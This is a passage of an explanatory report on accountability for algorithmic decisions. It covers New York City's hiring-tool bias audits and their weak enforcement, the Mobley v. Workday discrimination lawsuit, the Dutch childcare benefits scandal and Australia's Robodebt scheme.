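The ratio also does not reflect the number of people in each group. The department's rules give a hypothetical example of an audit of software that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The sample includes only 12 Asian women, three of whom got a high score. If three more had, their ratio would have been about 0.67.

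For software that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor counts how many members of each group score above the median. This can miss disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are interviewed at a third of the men's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of mismatch between the metric and actual use among the law's main defects.

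### One published audit: PwC, May 2026

PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, had an independent auditor test a screening tool it planned to introduce no earlier than June 17, 2026. PwC supplied 95,715 application records from June 2025 to April 2026, and the auditor finished on May 21 (PwC, 2026). These are the results by race and ethnicity. The last column, which is not in PwC's summary, is 100% minus the selection rate.

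| Group | Applications | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Did not pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more races | 3,955 | 86.22% | 1.00 | 13.78% |
| White | 24,464 | 86.17% | 1.00 | 13.83% |
| Black or African American | 6,550 | 83.21% | 0.97 | 16.79% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 6,674 | 80.27% | 0.93 | 19.73% |
| Asian | 41,715 | 70.27% | 0.81 | 29.73% |

Every ratio is above 0.8, so PwC's results raise no concern by the customary measure. But Asian applicants, who make up half of the people in the table, failed more than twice as often as white applicants. If they had passed at the white applicants' rate, about 6,600 more of them would have got through. The city chose to compare groups by the ratio of their pass rates, which makes a gap look much smaller than a ratio of failure rates would when most applicants pass.

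Women passed slightly less often than men (76.3% against 78.5%, a ratio of 0.97). The comparison covers more than 87,000 applications, so chance would almost never produce even this small a difference. There are therefore two gaps, and one is large enough to deserve an explanation.

The summary doesn't explain why Asian applicants had a lower pass rate. It doesn't identify any tool, vendor, auditor or job, or give the criteria for passing. The software may have undervalued Asian applicants, or more of them may have applied for jobs with tougher requirements. Pooling results from different jobs can create a gap by itself. Suppose 80% of applicants pass for one job and 40% for another, with no difference between groups in either. If nine in ten white applicants but only half of Asian applicants apply for the first job, their overall pass rates are 76% and 60%, a ratio of 0.79. Pooling can also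 hide discrimination in one job behind fair results in another.

The figures may not even describe the new tool. PwC explains that it used historic data because it hadn't yet deployed the software. It is unclear from the summary whether the auditor ran the software on old applications or the figures show how PwC's earlier process treated them.

The table also covers only 83,358 of the 95,715 records. The other 12,357 were incomplete, needed manual review or belonged to people whose race PwC didn't know. The city's rules call for a separate count of people in the unknown category, but the summary doesn't include one. If about 800 of the missing records belonged to Asian applicants who failed, the ratio would drop below 0.8.

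PwC also reserves the right to argue that the law doesn't cover its use of the tool. Even so, it told applicants more than most employers do.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

About five months after enforcement began, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues posed as job seekers and checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). The researchers explain why outsiders cannot know how many of the other employers were breaking the law.

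Some employers with no visible audit report are complying with the law and others are not, but outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". An employer may not use a covered tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Two companies can use the same model from the same vendor, and only one has to publish an audit because it gives the model's score more weight. An employer may also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have completed an audit and withheld it as a legal risk. Some employers send their notices by email, and others post their documents where applicants are unlikely to look.

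The same problem affects the good results. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in an early set of 13 audit reports, which Wright and colleagues had collected, were above 0.8. The published audits can't show whether this is because hiring software is mostly fair by this measure or because employers with bad ratios didn't publish them. Employers in effect decide whether to be in the sample, and one with a bad ratio has a strong reason to reconsider whether the law covers its tool, since publishing could provoke a discrimination lawsuit far more expensive than the city's fines.

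In a longer search, Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, looked for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had a published audit. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, although the law may not cover much of that software.

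The search for audits took six researchers hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address. A rejected applicant might therefore be unable to find the audit that applied to her by the following year, and nobody can check whether a tool has improved unless someone saved the earlier audit.

Many of the audit reports also lacked demographic data for some applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues calculated that accounting for these people could often put the tools below the four-fifths line. The city forbids auditors to infer race or sex from other information. An employer that doesn't ask applicants about them, or has too few applicants, can use pooled data from other employers or "test data". The city's only requirement for test data is an explanation of where it came from. The ban on inference is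 sensible, since a guess from a surname can easily be wrong, but it means that an audit may describe people who never applied to the company that publishes it.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about the law between July 2023 and January 2024. Auditors said they had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Nine interviewees described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they had to address because their clients cared about it, although the law never mentions it. The researchers also found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered themselves exempt.

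These interviews can't show how common each problem is. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and those who accepted may have had more to complain about than the rest. Auditors also have a commercial interest in a broader law. The auditors' account of the definition is still convincing, because it fits the wording of the rules and the small number of reports the two other teams found.

### How the city enforced the law

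The department relied mainly on complaints, which are a poor way to enforce this law. A rejected applicant can't see how much weight an employer gave to a score, so she rarely knows whether she has grounds to complain. If the employer didn't notify her, she may not even know that it used software.

In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he found the enforcement "ineffective". When his staff made test calls to 311, the city's complaint line, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that an operator told one caller to take her complaint to the employer it was about.

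The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how employers had posted results. No tribunal has ruled on any of the 17, but the difference is too wide to attribute to borderline judgments. A fairly simple explanation is that the department hadn't used its own workbook for such reviews or asked the city's technology office for help, though it had arranged for that help and had admitted that it lacked technical staff.

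All 32 companies had published an audit. The department took their names from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU had compiled, so its review covered employers that had at least tried to comply and could not have caught one that ignored the law completely.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. This is a weak answer, because the department had looked only at companies with published audits. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints, better records and more use of technical experts. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a way to find violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

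There is some disagreement about whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. The Comptroller's reading seems better, because the law doesn't require a complaint before enforcement and the department had already reviewed 32 companies without waiting for one.

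The rules appear not to have changed in 2026. In August, the department's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still stated that the department "will begin enforcement" on July 5, 2023. The city adopted *Local Law 25 of 2026*, but that law only requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees.

The department's leadership has changed more than its rules. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, a national regulator. According to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by WilmerHale, a law firm that defends companies, he has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and has shown he is willing to seek large sums and hold individuals liable. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards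 regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. But his early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions, so hiring audits will have to compete with them for investigators.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression (Fisher Phillips, *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*). He alleges that Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). He sued in 2023. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) summarises his claim as a pattern of screening that disproportionately rejects Black applicants, people over 40 and people with disabilities, in violation of several federal statutes and California law.

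The defendant in a hiring discrimination case is usually the employer. Mobley would have had to sue more than 100 employers, each of which had rejected him perhaps once, and a single rejection is almost no evidence of bias. He sued Workday, the software vendor, instead. Federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Mobley argues that Workday is an agent because companies delegate part of their hiring to it when they let its software recommend some applicants and reject others. Workday answered that it supplies software and its customers decide whom to hire.

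Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint but let Mobley amend it, and the amended version survived (Holland & Knight, 2025). In July 2024 she rejected his alternative claim that Workday was an employment agency but accepted the agent theory as plausible. According to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she accepted it because he had plausibly claimed that the tools participate in hiring decisions. On that reasoning, a company that sells spreadsheets doesn't become an agent when a manager uses one to sort applicants, because the manager still decides how to sort them.

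One argument for the theory is that without it, nobody could be held liable for some intentional discrimination. Suppose a vendor deliberately built its software to reject older people and hid this from its customers. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they had no discriminatory intent, and the vendor would not be liable because it was not an employer.

One objection to treating Workday as an agent of employers is that an agent normally acts under the direction of the person it serves, and Workday serves many companies whose jobs it knows little about. Some employers can also switch the AI features on or off. The usual defence in a disparate-impact case, that a test measures what the job requires, depends on facts the employer has. If vendors are agents, they may have to show that their scores were relevant to thousands of jobs they never defined. That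 would be difficult, but a vendor that sells rankings of applicants for a job has already implied that the rankings are relevant to that job.

In February 2025 Mobley asked the court to let other people join his age claim. On May 16 Judge Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective of people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and been denied what the order calls employment recommendations. Unlike in most class actions, people have to opt in to a collective action, and certification at this stage mainly allows the lawyers to notify them. The judge approved collective treatment only for an early phase of the case (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

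Workday argued that the applicants had too little in common. They had different qualifications and had applied to different employers, and one of the tools could train itself on each employer's workforce, so its effects would vary. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that Judge Lin found a common policy in the use of Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. The shared injury was the loss of a chance to compete on equal terms, whether or not each person would have got the job. Workday also warned that the collective might include "hundreds of millions" of people. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that objection, writing that "[a]llegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

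Joining the lawsuit was harder than that ruling might suggest. Workday didn't want to disclose its customer list. In a *Notice of Tentative Ruling*, the court accepted that disclosure could harm the company and proposed that applicants type in the employers' names themselves. Someone who had sent out dozens of applications in 2021 would have to remember which employers they had applied to. KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* gave the deadline for joining as March 7, 2026.

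In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, agree with that reading, but the California district court rejected it in 2017. Workday contended that the 2017 decision was no longer valid after *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court ruling that ended judges' deference to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Judge Lin refused, at least in part, to dismiss the case. If a higher court eventually agrees with Workday, the collective will lose its legal basis, because older applicants would have to prove intentional discrimination.

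The latest ruling, in June 2026, requires Workday to face claims that its software also broke California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* explains that the company's headquarters in California gave those claims a sufficient basis. The state claims may matter a good deal if the federal age claim fails on appeal.

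The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley early in the case, but the federal government has since pulled back. The EEOC later deleted the AI guidance that the brief had cited, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs may still bring disparate-impact claims, but with less federal help. Seyfarth Shaw found that even before the order, the EEOC had never sued an employer over its use of AI, though in 2023 it settled a case about software that automatically rejected all older applicants.

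So far, the rulings have addressed who can sue whom, and for what. No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates, and the company denies that it does. Workday can present its evidence once both sides have finished gathering theirs.

### What an audit and a lawsuit can each reach

If a New York employer has published an audit like PwC's, a 28-year-old Asian man rejected by its software can read within minutes that Asian applicants pass less often, without hiring a lawyer or proving anything. Local Law 144 gives him no compensation, but he can still sue under other laws, and the published ratio would help him judge whether a suit is worthwhile. A 55-year-old woman rejected by the software would find no reason in the audit to suspect that anything is wrong, because it doesn't mention age. If the employer used Workday and she opted in to the lawsuit before the deadline, the lawsuit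 may help her more than the audits do.

The lawsuit also reaches evidence that the auditors can't get. A court can order Workday to hand over records of how it designed and tested its software. Under Local Law 144 the auditor works for an employer, which typically leases the software and, as Wright and colleagues observe, has no direct access to the training data or the inner workings of the model. The law's authors put the duty on employers partly because a city has little power over vendors based elsewhere. The result is that the party with the legal duty often lacks the information, and the party with the information has no duty. (European Union rules on high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, put many duties on the developer.)

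A remedy against the vendor could also reach more employers. If one employer finds a low ratio and stops using a tool, the vendor's other customers may keep using it, whereas a court order to correct the model would change it for all of them. But a lawsuit begins only after people have missed out on jobs, and three years after Mobley sued, the parties were still arguing about which laws applied. An employer can in principle learn of a problem from an annual audit before the next round of hiring, though this helps only if somebody acts on it.

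Bias audits and lawsuits can also conflict. Like a written impact assessment, a published ratio of 0.75 can later be used as evidence of what the employer knew. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has promised to protect employers that publish audits from liability.

Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that makes it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory, whatever the employer intended. The law also bars employers from using zip codes as a stand-in for a protected characteristic such as race. It contains the prohibition that New York's audit law lacks, but it requires no audit that would reveal a violation. Illinois must also write rules on how employers notify people about AI, and by June it had postponed them.

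Connecticut will require employers to notify applicants from October 2027 but, again, will not require audits. Its law states that using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim, and it allows courts to consider evidence that the employer tested for bias. Such evidence could help a careful employer in court, as the presumption in Colorado's repealed act could have. It would help less if the employer had found a serious disparity and left the software unchanged.

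Neither state's law settles whether vendors are liable. If the courts ultimately reject Mobley's agent theory, an employer sued over a biased ranking will have to defend a model it didn't build and often can't examine. Its best chance of recovering the cost from the vendor would be their contract, which the vendor may well have written.

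## Welfare systems: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt

When hiring software rejects someone unfairly, the vendor and the employer can blame each other. In a welfare system, a single government usually writes the rules, runs the software and demands the money, so it should be easier to find out who was careless. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme are two tests of that expectation. Dutch tax officials used a machine-learning model to choose which parents to check for errors and fraud, while Australian officials used simple division to calculate what welfare recipients supposedly owed. Both governments demanded large sums from people who owed little or nothing.

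### How the Dutch model chose parents

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance that covers much of the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks afterwards whether the parents were entitled to it. To decide whom to check, the authority used a risk classification model, which scored applications by their risk of inaccuracy, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) calls the model a self-learning algorithm. According to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, the model launched in 2013 and the authority developed the criteria for the risk profile.

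One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (Dutch News, 2021) reports Amnesty's finding that non-citizens received higher risk scores as a result. A low income also counted as a risk, which directed the checks at the families least able to repay a debt. This may have looked reasonable because poorer parents receive larger allowances, so their mistakes cost the state more.

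The tax authority kept separate records of Dutch citizens with a second nationality, whom a yes-or-no question about citizenship doesn't identify. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the authority should have deleted these records in 2014 but still had 1.4 million people registered as dual nationals in May 2018. The data protection regulator found that inspectors had used second nationality when deciding whether to investigate families, according to Dutch News' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021).

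The model selected the applications with the highest scores for an official to check by hand, but didn't itself accuse anyone or set any debts. The official wasn't told why a score was high, and so began the check suspicious but without knowing what to look for.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to be picked for checks or enforcement (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022). That figure covers all of the authority's supervision, so the officials' own choices may account for some of the gap.

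### What strict law and officials added

The model influenced who was checked, but the law determined the size of the debts. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. Until October 2019, the tax authority and the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, held that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share were entitled to no allowance at all for that year.

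Suppose a mother's childcare costs €10,000 a year. The allowance covers €9,000, and she has to pay the other €1,000 but can prove only €600 of it. Under the strict reading, she must repay all €9,000. Under the proportional reading that the court adopted in 2019, she keeps 90% of the €9,600 that she can show went to the childcare provider, or €8,640, and repays €360. The strict reading makes her debt 25 times as large, regardless of whether a model, an official or a random draw selected her file.

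Officials made matters worse by treating small administrative errors as signs of fraud and refusing ordinary payment plans to parents they had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence. They also investigated parents in groups. In a notorious case that began in 2013, they suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the allowances of hundreds of its customers, with little regard for what each family had done.

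The model also can't account for all of the harm. Chermaine Leysner, whose story opens Politico's article, got a letter in 2012, a year before the model launched, demanding that she repay her childcare allowance back to 2008. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer, but families whom officials selected for other reasons would still have faced ruinous debts.

### The warnings and how the scandal came to light

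In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, wrote in an internal memo that the office had acted unlawfully in the childminding case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors didn't follow her advice. In a report on 232 of the families that August, the National Ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of them as disproportionately harsh and also called for compensation. The parents still had to fight for their money.

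A few persistent people made the scandal public. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, represented parents from the agency and noticed how similar their cases were. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and from 2018 onwards journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL published their findings. Palmen's memo didn't become public until late 2020.

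Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, mostly from low-income families, were falsely accused of fraud. The government's early estimate was about 26,000 parents. By 2025 the government had recognised roughly 40,000 as victims.

### Resignations, fines and a criminal complaint

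Menno Snel, the junior finance minister responsible for the tax authority, resigned in December 2019. A year later a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, tax officials, parliament and the administrative courts. The whole cabinet accepted collective responsibility and resigned in January 2021. This did little lasting damage to Prime Minister Mark Rutte, who stayed on as caretaker, won the election two months later and formed another government.

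The data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined the finance minister, as head of the responsible ministry, €2.75 million for the unlawful use of nationality data (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). AP's internal policy normally limits fines to €1 million per breach, but it set that policy aside because the case was so serious, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*. In April 2022 it imposed a further €3.7 million fine over a separate blacklist of 270,000 people whom the tax authority had connected with possible fraud (AP, 2022). Fines like these put a breach on record, but when a ministry pays them to the treasury, they don't penalise individual officials or compensate parents.

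The finance ministry also reported its own tax service to prosecutors in May 2020, for possible discrimination and for extortion, which in Dutch law includes an official demanding money he knows isn't due. In January 2021 prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. The tax service, as part of the state, was immune from prosecution for this kind of work, and prosecutors saw no sign that individual officials had knowingly demanded money that parents didn't owe. The strict reading of the law helped the officials, because courts had repeatedly confirmed that the parents did owe the money.

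Parents have received more from the compensation scheme than from any of these proceedings, but the scheme has paid slowly. In December 2020 the government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, and parents who had lost more could claim the rest. Assessing those larger claims took years, and courts ordered the state to make penalty payments to parents when it missed its deadlines. In late 2024 Palmen became the junior minister in charge of the recovery programme.

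A second parliamentary inquiry warned in February 2024 that similar injustices could happen again. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because it risked discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Robodebt involved no machine learning. Australia's Department of Human Services paid out benefits, and its Department of Social Services was responsible for the underlying law and policy. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office had a figure for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) describes how the scheme compared the two:

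1. Take the person's annual pay from the tax office's records.
2. Spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. Compare the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, invite the person to prove that they hadn't under-reported their income.
5. If they didn't prove it, demand repayment of the benefits that the averaged income seemed to rule out.

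Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, from July to December, for a total of A$26,000. She then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13 fortnights, from January to June. She claims benefits for that second period and truthfully reports no income. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

- Averaged income: 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
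- Benefit at that income: 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$200
- Supposed overpayment: 600 − 200 = A$400 a fortnight
- False debt: 13 × 400 = A$5,200

A man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, hid it and claimed benefits in the same 13 fortnights would get the same bill, but he would owe the money. Telling the two cases apart requires records such as payslips, because the annual total is the same in both. Human Services had the power to ask employers for this information and had done so in older reviews when necessary. Under Robodebt, it left recipients to get the evidence themselves, and some needed records from as far back as 2010.

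The error was also predictable. An expert who reported to the later public inquiry explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging is especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Deanna Amato, who brought the test case against the scheme, was a student in 2012. The Conversation reports that the government claimed she owed A$2,754 for that year, sent letters to her old address and took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87.

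Mortgage Business puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Some victims went without food, and some took their own lives.

### Five years of legal advice

Human Services had 866,857 unexamined cases in which tax records didn't match reported income, but only enough staff to review about 30,000 a year. In 2014 its compliance managers proposed automating the reviews, which one of them expected to save nearly A$1 billion over four years. Their staff wrongly believed that the law already allowed income averaging and that only departmental policy prevented it.

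In November 2014 a policy official at Social Services wrote that averaging didn't accord with the legislation, which required a fortnightly assessment, and that he couldn't see how anyone could defend the resulting decisions in court. On December 18 a departmental lawyer agreed, more cautiously, that such debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody passed this on to Human Services before Christmas. Two Social Services officials later testified that the proposal had struck them as laughable, or so bad that they wanted to swear, but neither had told Human Services.

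By mid-January 2015 Human Services had probably heard of the objection. In February Scott Morrison, the social services minister, approved further work based on a brief that mentioned averaging and the need to change the law. The proposal that a cabinet committee approved on March 25 mentioned neither. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had told Social Services that the revised scheme wouldn't rely on averaging.

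The scheme drew heavy public criticism at the end of 2016. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, warned people on television that "we will track you down" and that they might end up in prison. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, left the 2014 legal advice out of her department's first response. In a second response, the department included the advice but claimed it concerned a different proposal. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law.

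Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) show about 220,000 Robodebt reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards. If the Ombudsman had learned the truth and the government had stopped, about four in five reviews would not have happened.

An outside law firm also advised in August 2018 that the scheme was unlawful, and a government solicitor gave similar advice in March 2019, according to JURIST's *Australia royal commission* (2023). The March advice concerned Madeleine Masterton, who had challenged her debt in court and had a "very good" chance of winning. A department can keep an unlawful practice going for a long time by giving in to the few people who sue. Human Services dropped Masterton's debt, so the court never ruled on averaging, and the scheme ran for another eight months, as InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt*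 (2022) recounts.

The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, confirmed in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful. In November the government conceded Amato's case and announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. Stuart Robert, the minister responsible at the time, had privately doubted the scheme while defending it in public. He later said he was "responsible for holding the cabinet line" until formal advice arrived, according to InDaily's *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal* (2023). Renée Leon, who headed his department, testified that he had dismissed the Solicitor-General's advice when she presented it, which he denies.

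### The Royal Commission and the corruption inquiry

A new government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses, in August 2022. The commission's July 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It criticised Tudge for using the media to discourage scrutiny of the scheme. The Goulburn Post reported that the commission also found that another minister, Christian Porter, should at least have asked his department for its legal advice. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. It blamed its predecessor for the scandal, which was obviously in its political interest, but the commission's evidence supports much of what it said.

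The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended plain-language explanations of automated decisions, access to the algorithms for independent experts, and a body with power to audit such systems for fairness and technical faults. These measures would have been closer to an outside check than anything that existed in 2015.

The royal commission used a sealed chapter of its report to refer six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. After complaints, an inspector found that that body's head had a conflict of interest involving one of the six and hadn't sufficiently removed himself from the decision. An independent delegate reversed the decision in February 2025.

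The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings in March 2026. It concluded that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and it cleared the other four, including Morrison. It referred nobody for prosecution. Withnell and Wilson had made their most damaging admissions under compulsion in its hearings, and the law doesn't allow prosecutors to use such evidence in a criminal trial. The commission thought that without those admissions, a jury would have reasonable doubt about what each of them knew and intended.

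In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct over Robodebt. They included Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services when the scheme began, and Renée Leon. Those who had already left the service faced no penalty beyond the publicity.

### Paying people back

The government settled the first class action in November 2020, agreeing to repay A$751 million that it had unlawfully collected and to add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*. The settlement mostly returned people's own money and included little for their stress or for what they had lost while the government held it.

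The royal commission could not award compensation, but its evidence of what officials had known gave the victims' lawyers grounds to appeal against the settlement in September 2024. The government then agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, and the Federal Court approved the new settlement on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Legal and administrative costs bring the total to A$548.5 million.

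The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered for a share. That is only about a third of the number from whom the government collected money. An equal split would give each registrant A$3,800. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that anyone who failed to register by March 6, 2026, would get nothing. This condition was ill suited to people whose trouble had often begun with an official letter they missed or didn't understand.

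In August 2026, after the court's approval, the company that had financed the lawsuit appealed over its own payout, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026). In September parliament passed a law that exempts the compensation from tax and from the income tests for benefits (OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) lists its stages). Without the exemption, some victims might have lost benefits because of the compensation.

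### What an assessment beforehand would have caught

Asking whether the law allowed the department to calculate a debt from average income would probably have been enough to stop Robodebt. The anti-corruption commission concluded that, with competent independent legal advice, the scheme would very likely not have been approved without a change in the law, "if at all". The New Daily puts the scheme's eventual cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. If a legal opinion had cost A$100,000, even a 1 in 24,000 chance of avoiding that cost would have justified buying it.

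A questionnaire alone might not have helped. On the checklist that came with the draft budget proposal, Human Services staff answered that someone had assessed the legal risk and that no legislation was required. The anti-corruption commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted the department's lawyers about either answer. Canada's impact assessment, which departments also fill in themselves, could go wrong in the same way unless someone outside the project checks the answers.

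Human Services could also have tested averaging on its years of completed payslip reviews, by comparing the true debts with those that averaging would have produced. Its staff did part of this work. An analysis from late 2014 found that averaging increased debts by 13%, and another found that it produced an overpayment in 94% of the cases examined. These cases already had a mismatch in their records, so many of the debts may have been real, but with a figure that high, somebody should have checked how many weren't.

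Comparing the Dutch model's selection rates by nationality, much like the impact ratio in New York's hiring audits, would have revealed the discrimination in the model's first year. The Human Rights Institute did a similar analysis eight years later. European data protection law also requires an organisation to seek its data protection officer's advice when it assesses the impact of risky data processing. Enforcement Tracker's *Dutch Tax and Customs Administration* lists this rule among those the tax authority broke with its blacklist.

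However, an assessor who examined only the model could have removed nationality, confirmed that the model now selected parents evenly, and approved a system that still demanded €9,000 from a parent who was missing €400 in receipts. To find that danger, the assessor would have had to ask what happens to a parent the model selects by mistake.

### Whether anybody was personally at fault

Many people contributed to both scandals, but neither is purely a case of the problem of many hands. In 2021 the judge who approved the first Robodebt settlement came close to treating Robodebt as one. He called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" that should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials, but he saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. He remarked that one should usually prefer a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as an explanation.

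Later inquiries obtained more evidence, and it does not support the claim that nobody was personally at fault.

| Office | What the record shows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Knew that averaging was central to the scheme and told Social Services that it wasn't | Finding of serious corrupt conduct, no prosecution |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman, then misdescribed it | Finding of serious corrupt conduct, no prosecution |
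| Scott Morrison, social services minister | Approved a brief that mentioned averaging and a change in the law, then took to cabinet a proposal that mentioned neither | Cleared of corrupt conduct |
| Managers of the Dutch benefits office | Had a legal adviser's memo in 2017 that the office had acted unlawfully | No criminal investigation |
| The Dutch cabinet | Was politically responsible for the benefits office | Resigned in 2021 |

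The case against Withnell is strong because there is no innocent way to reconcile what he told Social Services with the scheme's planned scale. He said staff would investigate each case by hand and average income only as a last resort. Information Age reports that the scheme was meant to carry out 867,000 reviews in three years, and doing them that way would have required almost ten times the staff capacity. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission did not find that he meant to deceive the cabinet, because colleagues may have persuaded him by then that the scheme needed no new law. It also blamed his department's "profound ignorance of social security law", a rushed timetable and unreasonable pressure from a superior. Withnell's dishonesty and the department's systemic negligence were both necessary for the failure, since a competent legal review would probably have exposed what he was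 hiding.

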